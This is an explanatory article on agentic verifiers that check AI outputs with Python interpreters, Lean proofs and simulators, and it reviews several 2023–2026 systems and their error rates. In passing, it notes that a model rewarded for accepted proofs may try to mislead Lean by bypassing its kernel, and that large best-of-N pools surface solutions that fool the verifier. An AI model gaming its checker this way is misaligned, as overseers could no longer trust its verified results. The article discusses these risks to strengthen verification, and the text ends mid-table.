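# Agentic Verification of AI Outputs with Theorem Provers, Code Execution and Simulators

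## What a verifier is and what tools add to it

A verifier is a model or program that decides whether a piece of work, called the candidate, is correct, or scores how likely it is to be correct. The candidate may be an answer, a proof, a program, an engineering design or the result of a long task that an AI agent carried out. Developers of language models use verifiers to supply rewards in training, to choose among several responses when a model is in use, and to mark models in evaluations where human marking would cost too much. Many of these verifiers are themselves language models, and most of those make a one-shot check, which means they read the candidate and give a verdict in a single pass. An agentic verifier first chooses checks and runs them in a tool such as a theorem prover, a code interpreter or a simulator, then uses the results in its verdict.

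*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A user asks for a poem of at least 350 words about the beauty and uses of eucalyptus trees. A judge that only reads the poem gives its length as 392 words and passes it. TIR-Judge, the paper's verifier, can also run Python. It reads the poem to check the verse form and topic, finds both acceptable, and then writes a short program that splits the text at its spaces and counts the pieces. The program prints 321, so the judge fails the poem.

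The program did only part of the judging. The judge still had to read the text to decide whether it was a poem and whether it was about eucalyptus. The judge also chose to split the text at spaces, one of several conventions, which counts "grey-green" as one word and a free-standing dash as another. That choice hardly matters here, with 29 words to spare, but it would decide the verdict at 349 words. Finally, the interpreter counted a copy of the poem that the judge had typed into the program. If the judge had dropped a stanza, the program would have returned an exact count of the wrong text.

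Xu and colleagues also print a pair of transcripts in which the reading judge makes several errors. The judge had to choose between two responses to a prompt for a letter to a friend, written in all capitals and with the letter O at least forty times. Qwen3-8B, the open-weight model from which they trained the larger version of TIR-Judge, counted sentence by sentence. It counted two Os in a sentence that has five. It gave response A a total of 23, though its listed subtotals add up to 26, and response B a total of 20. It then preferred B for having more Os. TIR-Judge ran a count, got 58 for A and 60 for B, found lower-case letters in B, and chose A.

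### One-shot and agentic checking as formulas

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write a one-shot check as a function:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, and $C$ is the context supplied with it, such as the user's request, marking rules or a reference answer. $J$ is the judge, and $\hat{y}$ is its verdict. For the poem, $x$ is the text, $C$ is the request with its 350-word minimum, and $\hat{y}$ is "meets the requirements". All the steps between input and verdict happen inside the model.

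The agentic check is a loop, and each round of it begins with the choice of an action:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The subscript $t$ counts steps. The state $s_t$ is everything the verifier has to go on at step $t$, and $s_0$ is just the candidate and the initial context. The policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the verifier picks its next action $a_t$, given the state; the sign $\sim$ means that it draws the action from a probability distribution, as language models do. A function $\Omega$ carries out the action and returns an observation, $o_t = \Omega(a_t)$. The update $u$ then folds the action and the observation into the next state:

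$$s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Checking stops at step $T$, and a function $g$ maps the final state to the verdict, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$. A designer can fix $T$ in advance, or the verifier can determine during checking when it has enough evidence to stop.

For the poem, $s_0$ holds the text and the request. The judge checks form and topic by reading, then writes the program $a_0$ to count the length. $\Omega$ is the Python interpreter, and its output $o_0$ is 321. The update adds the program and its output to the transcript, which gives $s_1$. No further check is necessary, so $T = 1$, and $g(s_1)$ is "fails" because 321 is less than 350. In TIR-Judge, $u$ only appends the latest reasoning, code and output to the transcript, and one language model serves as both $\pi$ and $g$, so only $\Omega$ lies outside the model.

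The gain comes from the observation, the only part the judge did not make up. But the judge chose the action that produced it and has to interpret it afterwards, and either step can go wrong. A policy can test the wrong claim, for example by counting lines when the request was about words. A judge can also misread a correct output. You et al. list such failures, add that a stored mistake can carry over into later steps, and warn that the resulting verdict may still look well supported.

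Their survey defines agentic judging fairly broadly. It requires at least one separate check whose result informs the verdict, but the verifier need not have chosen that check. A pipeline that always runs the same test suite and gives the results to a judge therefore qualifies. Long step-by-step reasoning in a single pass does not qualify, nor does a vote among ten judges who each score the whole candidate, nor a plan of checks that nobody carries out. The survey also excludes a theorem prover on its own, because it is not a language-model judge, but includes judges that criticise one another's reasons without using tools. Agentic verification with theorem provers, code and simulators is a narrower category, in which the model selects the checks and a tool supplies the findings.

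You et al. justify the loop by pointing to evidence that the judge lacks. The deciding fact may be the state of a file, a database or a web page, which the supplied text does not record, or a fact about the world that the judge never learned, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. The poem is a different case because its length follows entirely from the text in front of the judge, and the reading judge computed it incorrectly. A tool can therefore either supply information that the judge lacks or reliably do a computation that the judge could in principle have done itself.

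### What a proof, a run and a simulation settle

A proof establishes that a formal statement is true. The proof assistant Lean combines a language for stating theorems and writing proofs with a small program, the kernel, which according to Lean's reference manual only checks proofs. Lean also has tactics, which automate parts of building a proof, but the kernel checks what they produce, so a bug in a tactic does not undermine the system's soundness. This guarantee holds only if the kernel ran. The manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts meant to mislead, for example by using a setting that bypasses the kernel, and it recommends additional steps against the latter. These steps may well be needed when a language model is rewarded for every accepted proof.

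The kernel has no access to the English sentence that the theorem is supposed to express. Suppose someone wants to prove that a sorting program works, and states formally that its output is always in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies that statement, and Lean will accept a proof of this, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. Turning a claim in ordinary language into a statement that a proof assistant can check is called formalisation, and a person or a model has to judge whether the formal statement is faithful to the original claim.

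Running a program shows what it does on the inputs tested. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in his note *EWD268* that a program has far too many possible inputs for sampling to demonstrate correctness. Testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, notes that Dijkstra allowed for exceptions. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, one can run them all, and even if it has infinitely many, a test can rule out a bug on the input tested. One run is enough to check the word count because there is only one poem, but it would not show that a program counts the words of every text correctly.

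When a verifier tests a program by running it, the choice of tests determines how strongly a pass suggests that the program is correct. For example, testing a sorting program on three short lists without repeated items will not reveal that it drops duplicates. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) trains a verifier to write programs that generate test inputs, rewarding it for valid inputs on which candidate programs behave differently. If a problem has one right output, two programs that disagree cannot both be correct, but somebody still has to know or work out the right output to tell which is wrong.

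A simulator computes how a modelled system would behave. Its result shows what the model predicts, but not how well the model matches the real system, which is called its fidelity. For example, a footbridge simulator might calculate how far the deck sags under a crowd, given figures for the stiffness of the steel and the joints. If the joints as built are less stiff than the figure used in the model, a design can pass in the simulator and still sag too far on site.

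Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, because such systems are never closed and model results are not unique. Agreement between prediction and observation confirms a model only in part. Inferring from this agreement that the model is true affirms the consequent, since a false model might also predict well. The argument has less force for an engineer simulating a steel frame, who usually knows the parts far better than a hydrologist knows an aquifer. It still applies, though, because the engineer cannot check the stiffness figure by running the same simulator again.

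### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier that passes or fails candidates can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is passing a wrong candidate, and its rate is the share of wrong candidates that pass. False rejection is failing a correct candidate, and its rate is the share of correct candidates that fail. The counts in this table are invented.

| Invented counts | Verifier passes | Verifier fails | Total |
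| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct candidates | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong candidates | 18 | 102 | 120 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The false acceptance rate is 18/120, or 15%, and the false rejection rate is 8/80, or 10%. Precision, the share of passed candidates that are correct, is 72/90, or 80%. Recall, the share of correct candidates that pass, is 72/80, or 90%, which is one minus the false rejection rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is about 0.85 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a verifier cannot get a high F1 by passing everything when most candidates are wrong.

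Precision depends on the proportion of candidates that are correct as well as on the verifier. If the same verifier, with the same error rates, checks 200 attempts at harder problems and only 20 are correct, it passes 18 correct candidates and 27 wrong ones, and precision drops from 80% to 40%. Precision measured on easy problems is therefore a poor guide to precision on hard ones.

Authors also differ in which candidates they count as positives. The figures above count correct candidates as positives. If the task is to catch errors, the wrong candidates are the positives, and the same table gives the same verifier a precision of 102/110 (93%), a recall of 102/120 (85%) and an F1 of about 0.89.

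Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict. The usual test for these is best-of-N selection, in which a model generates N candidates and the one the verifier ranks highest becomes the answer. *V-STaR* (2024) calls this best-of-k. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used the method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected 8,500 school mathematics problems, the dataset GSM8K, and fine-tuned a model from the GPT-3 family to solve them. The model then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. Cobbe and colleagues labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained another model on these labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. On test problems they again sampled 100 solutions and kept the top-ranked one. With a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each, this slightly beat a fine-tuned model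 of 175 billion parameters that answered once.

Best-of-N can succeed only if the pool contains a correct candidate, which is more likely when N is large. But a large N also makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one wrong candidate. If it accepts 15% of wrong candidates, and we assume for simplicity that its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten wrong candidates is $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%. In Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter system, results improved up to 400 samples per problem and then fell, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier.

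Their labels also contained errors. Some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and the labelling scheme counts these as correct. In one of their examples, the verifier gave such a solution a low score. The label makes this a false rejection, though Cobbe and colleagues thought the low score was deserved. Any measured error rate has this weakness because it depends on how someone decided which candidates were correct.

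### How verifiers came to use tools

The GSM8K verifier judged solutions from their text alone. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier still worked well with a much larger generator, which suggested to them that it relied more on coarse cues than on thorough checking. Two years later, in *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) added tools to the checking step. Their method needs no training. A model drafts an answer, checks it with a tool, writes a critique and revises, for up to three or four rounds. The tool was Google search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for programs that solve arithmetic problems. For comparison, they ran the same routine without the tool, so the model criticised its answer from memory.

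On factual questions, most of the improvement came from search. On AmbigNQ, a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT matched the reference answer in 51.8% of cases before any revision, 55.2% after criticising itself from memory and 62.0% after searching. Results on arithmetic were mixed. On GSM8K, most of ChatGPT's gain came without the tool, as its score rose from 72.5% to 77.0% without feedback from the interpreter and to 78.2% with it. An older model, text-davinci-003, lost 1.8 points on GSM8K without the tool and gained 2.1 with it, but lost 3.3 points either way on SVAMP, another arithmetic set. A plausible reason is that search supplies facts the model does not have, while the model can find many of the errors in a short program by reading it.

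Gou and colleagues also tried the routine on toxic text, where the estimated probability of a toxic continuation from ChatGPT fell from 19% to 4%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the same scoring service guided the rewriting and measured the outcome. In a more telling test, they revised only the answers they already knew to be wrong, and ChatGPT reached 83.9% on GSM8K, compared with 78.2% when they revised everything. Apart from sampling noise, the gap of 5.7 points consists of right answers that the routine falsely rejected and turned into wrong ones.

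By 2025 and 2026 researchers were training verifiers to use their tools. Xu and colleagues found that a Python interpreter improved untrained Qwen3 judges by less than 1% or made them worse, and they used reinforcement learning to teach the judges to use it. The verifier in *AgentV-RL* (2026) may call Python up to three times per candidate, but the tool again accounts for only part of the improvement, since the same checking routine without Python already did much better than the base model. In *VerifierBench* (2026), an agent must write a verifier as a program that passes or fails other agents' work. The benchmark then runs that program on hidden candidates, some correct and some wrong. Before then, the agent can test its verifier only on candidates it made up.

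## Checking mathematical answers with a Python interpreter

Researchers often test tool-using verifiers on school and competition mathematics, where most problems have one short answer to compare with a key. The verifier in *AgentV-RL*, built by a team mostly at Fudan University, is a version of Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters. It examines each solution in two passes. The forward pass starts from the problem and checks whether each step justifies the next. The backward pass starts from the final answer, works out what must be true for it to hold, and traces those requirements back to the problem's conditions. The team added the backward pass to catch solutions that read smoothly but ignore a condition or skip part of an argument. They call the two passes agents, though after training a single model performs both under different instructions.

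### One solution, checked backwards

One of the paper's transcripts concerns a problem that gives the product of two polynomials and asks for $a+b$:

$$(3t^2+5t+a)(4t^2+bt-2)=12t^4+26t^3-8t^2-16t+6$$

The correct values are $a=-3$ and $b=2$, so the answer is $-1$. The candidate solution expands the left side incorrectly, with $(4a+5b-10)t^2$ instead of $(4a+5b-6)t^2$ and $(-2a-4b+10)t$ instead of $(ab-10)t$. These errors lead to $a=-3$ and $b=11/2$, and a final answer of $5/2$.

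Each pass has three stages: plan, validate and verdict. The planning prompt allows no calculation or judgement, so the verifier only lists what it will check. Here it reasons that $5/2$ can be right only if $a$ and $b$ are right, that they must satisfy a correct set of equations, and that those equations must come from a correct expansion. So it plans to check the expansion, then the equations, then the values. A forward pass would probably check the same things in the same order, so the two passes can overlap a good deal.

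In the validation stage, the verifier checks the items one at a time. Each turn ends with a Python program to run, a marker that the item is finished, or a marker that the whole analysis is over. The verifier multiplies out the brackets by hand and finds that two terms differ from the candidate's. It then gets the same result from a five-line program that uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Finally, it substitutes $b=11/2$ into $3b+20=26$, one of the candidate's equations, and gets $73/2$ instead of 26 on the left side. In the verdict stage, it reviews these findings and answers "false".

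The interpreter confirmed the correct expansion, which the verifier had already worked out. The substitution that exposed the contradiction needed no tool either. The verifier also missed that with $a=-3$, the candidate's third equation gives $b=8$, not $11/2$. This oversight did not affect the verdict, but it would matter to anyone using the review to repair the solution.

For best-of-N selection, the score of a solution $y$ to a problem $x$ is the probability that the model assigns to the verdict "true", averaged over the two passes:

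$$s(x,y)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{\text{forward}}+p_{\text{backward}}\right)$$

When the solver is going to revise its work, the team uses a stricter rule that accepts a solution only if both passes accept it. Suppose each pass accepts 20% of bad solutions and rejects 10% of good ones. If their errors were independent, the combined check would accept only 4% of bad solutions but reject 19% of good ones. Since the same model makes both passes, their errors will tend to coincide, and the combined rates will be closer to the 20% and 10% of a single pass.

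### Training on verdicts

The team sampled eight solutions to each of a large set of public mathematics problems and dropped problems where all eight were right or all eight were wrong. A language model then acted as the forward or backward agent on the remaining solutions, and the team kept only the transcripts whose verdict matched the known label. They trained Qwen3-4B to reproduce 15,000 of these transcripts. The filter is fairly weak because a verdict has only two possible values, so a badly reasoned check can match the label by luck.

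Reinforcement learning on a further 50,000 samples followed. For each problem and solution the model writes eight checks, and each earns a reward $r_i$ of $+1$ for a right verdict or $-1$ for a wrong one. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each check with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

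Training makes the text of a check more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If six of the eight verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so $A_i$ is about $+0.58$ for each right check and $-1.73$ for each wrong one. If all eight verdicts agree, they earn the same reward, and the training procedure skips the group.

Both training stages exclude the interpreter's output from the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so the model reads the output but isn't trained to predict it. Including the output might teach the model to memorise what programs print, which it doesn't need to know because it can run them. The reward doesn't depend on how the model reached its verdict, so the model gets no extra reward for calling Python or finding the actual error.

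### Which baseline the gain refers to

The team compared verifiers by generating 128 solutions to each problem with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and having every verifier select from the same 128. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, Gaokao2023 comes from Chinese university entrance exams, and AIME24 is the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The reward models in the table either give one score to a whole solution (outcome reward models) or score each step (step-level reward models).

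| Verifier choosing among 128 solutions | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentV-RL verifier, 4B | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think, one-shot check | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, step-level | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, outcome | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, outcome | 53.8 | 87.6 | 39.7 | 36.7 |

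*AgentV-RL* claims in its abstract that its verifier beats the best outcome reward models by 25.2%. That figure is the percentage-point gap on MATH500 between the verifier's 79.0 and Skywork's 53.8, and Skywork is not the best outcome model on that test. The relevant comparison for agentic checking is with Qwen3-4B-Think, the same base model making a one-shot check, where the gap is 6.6 points. On GSM8K, the step-level reward model beats the verifier by 2.1 points, although the paper claims significant leads there too. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the verifier's 53.3% is 16 correct answers, against 14 for the step-level model and 11 for the one-shot check.

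Even the 6.6 points overstate the effect of the agentic design, because the one-shot judge had no training in verification. It was also prompted to test substitutions mentally and not to solve the problem again, except for a trivial local derivation. The prompt refers to an "Expected Answer" that the template never supplies, which may have made its judgments worse. The two verifiers therefore differ in training and prompting, as well as in interpreter access and number of passes.

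The choice of base model matters at least as much as the method. The team also built a version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which scored 60.6 on MATH500. That is much higher than the 45.2 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored without the method, but still well below the 72.4 Qwen3-4B scored by reading alone.

In a second experiment, the solver revised its answers using the verifier's criticism. After three rounds it reached 89.8% on MATH500 with the trained verifier and 84.8% with Qwen3-4B-Think. However, the first-round rates of corrected and spoiled answers imply a starting accuracy of 43.2% with the trained verifier and 47.0% with each of the other five, though the paper states that all of them began from the same solutions. The final accuracies may still be right, but the reported correction rate of 41.6% is doubtful.

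### How much comes from the interpreter

An ablation, in which the researchers removed one component and measured again, shows roughly where the 6.6 points came from. Without Python, the plan, validate and verdict routine scored 77.4 on MATH500, so the routine and its training account for 5.0 points and the interpreter for 1.6. On Gaokao2023, they account for 3.1 and 2.3 points respectively.

With smaller pools of 32 and 64 solutions, the interpreter added 0.6 and 0.2 points on MATH500. The gains were positive in every comparison on the two benchmarks, but small. On 500 problems, 1.6 points is eight problems, and the standard error of a score near 79% is about 1.8 points. Using the same solutions for both versions removes some of that noise. But if the version without Python is the trained verifier with its interpreter switched off, the comparison may overstate the interpreter's benefit,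 because that model had learnt to rely on it.

The verifier doesn't use Python very often. Over both passes it made 1.6 calls on average, and about one call in ten ended in a Python error. The median number of calls was zero for wrong verdicts and one for right verdicts, so at least half of the wrong verdicts came without any computation outside the model. This difference is weak evidence that calling the tool helps, since problems that suit a program may be easier to judge.

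Most of the extra computation also goes to text. A full check took 8,349 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) and 323 seconds, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the one-shot check. The team timed these on one A100 graphics processor handling batches of 128, so a single check on an idle machine would probably finish sooner. Choosing among 128 solutions takes about 1.07 million tokens of checking per problem, compared with about 0.33 million for the one-shot check. Either pass alone takes roughly half as much computation as the pair. Each did fairly well by itself in the team's tests, though the combination did best.

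A developer could run three one-shot checks and average their scores for the price of one agentic check. The main comparison runs the one-shot judge only once on each solution, so it cannot show whether the forward and backward structure works better than simply repeating the one-shot check.

As in Gou and colleagues' arithmetic tests, the interpreter may add little because the model can already do most of the computation in text. The model's remaining mistakes would then be in choosing what to compute. The team's trial on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, fits this explanation. The tool in that trial was web search, and the trained verifier correctly judged 66% of answers, compared with 40% for the base model. Training and structure also contributed to that gap, and the trial used only 150 questions.

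### Code as a filter for small models

Much smaller models have more to gain from running code. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) studies verifiers with about a billion parameters or fewer. In its first experiment, two Llama models checked calculations with three-digit numbers. As the calculations grew longer, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed accurate, while the 1-billion-parameter model became much less accurate. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the decline.

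Their method uses code as a filter in front of a reward model. The small model turns the calculations in a solution into a program, runs it, and compares the result with what the solution claims. This gives a value $f$ of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The reward model gives a score $r$ for overall correctness, and in the simplest version the system picks the solution with the highest product:

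$$y^*=\arg\max_{y_i}\; f(x,y_i)\,r(x,y_i)$$

Suppose the reward model gives a fluent solution 0.9 and a clumsy one 0.6, but the fluent one contains a multiplication error. The filter sets the fluent solution's score to zero, so the clumsy one wins. If the checking program is wrong and the fluent solution is correct, the filter still sets its score to zero, and no later step can restore it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In AgentV-RL, by contrast, the verifier can discount a suspicious program output when it reaches its verdict.

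In the experiments, the system sampled 64 solutions and added up the scores of those that shared a final answer. With this method, Llama-3.2-1B, acting as both solver and verifier, beat a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500. A 1-billion-parameter verifier with the filter also beat an 8-billion-parameter verifier without it. Both models were first trained to check solutions using the outputs of larger models, so the comparison doesn't apply to small models as released.

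The code added 611 tokens per solution, or about 14%, to the 4,431 that the written verification already took. The filter helped most in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability. It lowered the score in geometry, where the decisive step is often hard to express as a calculation, and on the hardest of the five difficulty levels.

Kang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. If the numbers $a$ and $b$ each take one of $M$ values, there are $M\times M\times(2M-1)$ possible claims of the form $a+b=c$, or about two billion for $M=1000$. They show that, under their assumptions, a learner without tools must store an amount of information that grows as $M^3$, while a learner with a tool needs to store none. The argument is suggestive, but it treats addition as a table of separate facts, which anyone who knows column addition doesn't need. It also assumes that the tool check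 always returns the correct verdict, although the model could write the wrong program.

### Training a judge to choose when to run code

TIR-Judge, which counted the words of a poem, also checks mathematics. Xu and colleagues trained it on about 26,000 examples in which it scores one response or picks the best of several. Its training differs from that of AgentV-RL mainly in the reward, which depends on how the judge works as well as on whether it is correct. A judgement gets a reward of 1 if it is correct, follows the required format and runs at most three programs without an error. A correct judgement that breaks one of the other conditions gets 0.1, and a wrong one gets 0. On questions of safety or general helpfulness, the judge gets the full reward only if it runs no code, so it learns when code is unnecessary.

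One version of the judge was first trained on 10,000 transcripts from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, was trained without such transcripts. It alternated between reinforcement learning and imitation of its own successful judgements. For each prompt, it imitated the successful judgement with the fewest tool calls. It did about as well as the first version.

The table shows how often these judges choose the better of two responses on the mathematics and instruction-following parts of the PPE benchmark. Guessing would score about 50%. RM-R1 is a judge trained to reason at length in text without tools.

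| Judge | Mathematics | Instruction following |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, reading | 80.2 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with Python, untrained | 85.2 | 60.8 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero, 8B | 94.0 | 80.8 |
| RM-R1, 32B, reading | 95.4 | 63.3 |

On mathematics, a large judge that has suitable training but only reads the answers does as well as TIR-Judge, a smaller model that uses Python. But TIR-Judge leads the larger model by more than 17 points on instruction following, where many prompts set conditions that a program can test exactly, such as a minimum number of letters.

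Xu and colleagues also trained a second judge on the same data with code execution disabled throughout, a control that the comparison in AgentV-RL lacks. The judge with code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following but slightly worse on chat and safety. They found that it was no slower than other reasoning judges, and credit this to training examples with short reasoning and few tool calls. A verifier can therefore use tools without being as slow as the one in AgentV-RL, which spends most of its extra time on written analysis.

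### Solving the problem again

*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) uses the interpreter differently. Its verifier needs no training, and in most of the experiments GPT-4o is both solver and verifier. The verifier first lists the conditions and the goal, splits the solution into steps, and checks that the steps are complete and consistent. Then it solves the problem itself with a tool and compares its answer with the solver's. It usually picks Python for mathematics, a symbolic solver for logic puzzles and web search for general knowledge.

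In one of their examples, the task is to find the smallest $n$ such that exactly half of the fractions $1/1, 1/2, \dots, 1/n$ have terminating decimals. A fraction $1/k$ terminates when $k$ has no prime factors other than 2 and 5. The candidate solution lists six such numbers up to 10 (1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10) and states that six is half of ten. The reading stage repeats this claim in its summary and finds every step consistent. The Python program then searches for the answer from scratch and returns 12, so the verifier rejects the solution.

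Because the program never used the candidate's arithmetic, the slip could not affect its result. Checking the steps in order lacks this protection, since a plausible but wrong line can mislead the reader. In a test on 350 problems from MATH, the larger collection behind MATH500, removing the tool stage lowered the verifier's accuracy from 85% to 75%, no better than a plain request to check the solution. Precision fell from 86% to 75%, while recall rose from 92% to 98%, so the tool stage had caught many wrong solutions but also rejected some correct ones. The accuracy drop is much larger than in the AgentV-RL ablation, but the two results aren't directly comparable because removing this stage takes away the second solution as well as Python.

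Solving the problem again gives much less protection against a misreading of the question. Suppose the solver leaves $1/1$ out of the list because it is a whole number. Of the remaining fractions, $1/2$ terminates and $1/3$ does not, so exactly half terminate at $n=3$. If the verifier misreads the question the same way, it will start its program's search at $k=2$. The program then runs without error, prints 3, and appears to confirm the wrong answer.

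The strength of the check therefore depends on how often the verifier makes the same mistakes as the solver. Suppose each misreads 10 questions out of 100. If their misreadings were independent, we'd expect the verifier to misread only one of the solver's 10, and the other nine would usually show up as disagreements. If the wording misleads both in the same way on eight of the 10, the verifier accepts eight wrong answers, though its own accuracy hasn't changed. Using one model for both roles makes such shared misreadings more likely. Han and colleagues don't measure how often they happen.

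A verifier can repeat the solver's misreading of a question even when it does not solve the question again. The backward pass in AgentV-RL, for example, returns to the conditions of the problem, but the model may interpret them as the solver did. A different model, or a person who reads only the question and the program, would check the interpretation more independently.

### Tool checks as a training signal

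Shared errors do more damage when a model trains on its own most common answers. Test-time reinforcement learning does this for questions that have no answer key. It samples many solutions to each question, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the solutions that reached it. If that answer is wrong, training makes it more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich et al., 2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

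Their method, T3RL, lets a tool check influence the vote. A verifier model turns each solution into a short Python program, runs it, and compares the output with the solution's final answer. If they match, the solution counts as $\omega$ votes, a number the researchers fix in advance, and otherwise as one vote. With $v_i=1$ for a match and $v_i=0$ for a mismatch, the total for an answer $a$ is

$$V(a)=\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\bigl(1+(\omega-1)v_i\bigr)$$

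The answer with the largest vote total becomes the training label. With $\omega=5$, a solution that passes the check counts as five votes and any other solution counts as one. Suppose 30 of 64 solutions give the same wrong answer, 20 give the right one, and the rest are scattered. If 3 of the wrong solutions and 12 of the right ones pass, the totals are 42 and 68, so the right answer wins although fewer solutions reached it. But if the wrong answer comes from misreading the problem, and the verifier misreads it in the same way, 15 of the 30 might pass. The wrong answer then gets 90 votes, and the check increases its lead from 10 votes to 22.

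Liao and colleagues trained five models of one to four billion parameters on each of three sets of mathematics problems. T3RL, with its check, had a higher average score than the plain majority vote in all 15 comparisons. The largest relative gain was 31.6%, on the 2024 AIME, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. That is one and a half more problems solved per attempt at the 30-problem exam.

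On MATH-500 the same model went from 73.0% to 74.6%, but the standard deviations between runs exceeded three points, so that result means little by itself. The consistency across models and problem sets is better evidence. The models also trained on the test questions, though without the answers, so the scores measure how well a model adapts to a given set of problems, not whether it improved at mathematics in general.

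## Proving the steps of a written solution in Lean

A Python program can check a calculation, but many steps in mathematics are claims about infinitely many cases. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the digit-sum test: an integer is a multiple of three exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of three. A program can confirm this for the first million integers, whereas a Lean proof covers every integer. Safe is one of several systems that translate a model's written solution into Lean, step by step or as a whole, and try to prove the translated statements.

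### How Lean decides a step

Suppose a solution contains the step "x squared is 4, so x is 2". In Lean this becomes a statement about every real number:

```lean
theorem step : ∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 = 4 → x = 2
```

The sign ∀ means "for every", ℝ is the set of real numbers, and the arrow means "implies". Lean can check that such a statement is well formed without determining whether it is true. A proof is usually a list of tactics. Lean expands them into a complete derivation, and the kernel checks each inference against a fixed set of logical rules. The derivation may use theorems from Mathlib, a large community library of definitions and results, because the kernel has checked those too.

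Readers don't have to trust the author of a proof that Lean accepts, or know how the author found it. A language model can therefore guess at a proof many times, and a wrong guess wastes only computing time. Readers still have to trust Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, and make sure that the proof adds no axioms of its own and leaves no gaps. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, though it gives a warning.

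The statement above is false, so a search for a proof will fail. A system can learn more by also trying to prove the negation:

```lean
theorem step_false : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 = 4 → x = 2 := by
  intro h
  have h2 := h (-2) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h2
```

The first line of the proof assumes, for contradiction, that the claim holds for every x. The second applies it to −2. The tactic `norm_num`, which does arithmetic, confirms that (−2)² is 4, so the claim gives −2 = 2. In the last line, `norm_num` shows that this is false, which completes the proof. If the problem had said that x is positive, the original step would have been correct, but the Lean statement would have needed the condition 0 < x. If the translator had omitted that condition, Lean would have refuted a correct step.

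A step can come out as proved, refuted or undecided, which means the search found neither a proof nor a disproof. According to Liu and colleagues, a search can fail on a correct step because the translation produced a statement that cannot be proved or because the prover ran out of attempts.

An undecided result is only weak evidence that a step is wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 steps are correct and the prover finds proofs for 80% of those, which is 72. Of the 28 undecided steps, 18 are correct and 10 are wrong. An undecided result therefore lowers the chance that a step is correct from 90% to 64%, so the step is still more likely to be right than wrong.

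### Checking a finished solution

This kind of checking goes back to *Don't Trust: Verify* (2024), in which Zhou, Staats and colleagues used Isabelle, an older proof assistant, to verify quantitative reasoning by language models. Liu and colleagues believe Safe was the first system to check such reasoning in Lean 4, the current version of Lean.

Safe splits a model's finished solution into steps and uses GPT-4o to write each step's claim in Lean. If a step transforms an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the hypothesis and the new one becomes the conclusion. GPT-4o has up to three attempts to write a statement that Lean can read. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs, then has up to 16 attempts to prove the statement.

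Safe puts each step in one of four states: it needs no check, GPT-4o could not formalise it, the prover proved it, or the prover failed to prove it. Steps that only repeat the question or sum up need no check. Safe doesn't try to prove negations, so a step the prover failed to prove may be wrong or undecided. The formal statements take earlier results as given, so if a solution copies 31 as 13 and then reasons correctly from 13, every later step can pass.

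A small neural network converts the sequence of states into a score between 0 and 1. Its input doesn't include the text of the solution, but the length of the sequence reveals the number of steps, so the network could learn partly from the length of a solution rather than from Lean's results. Safe combines this score with the score of a step-level reward model, which takes the text as input, and picks the best of five solutions.

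| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Math 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One solution | 49.1 | 76.9 | 40.8 |
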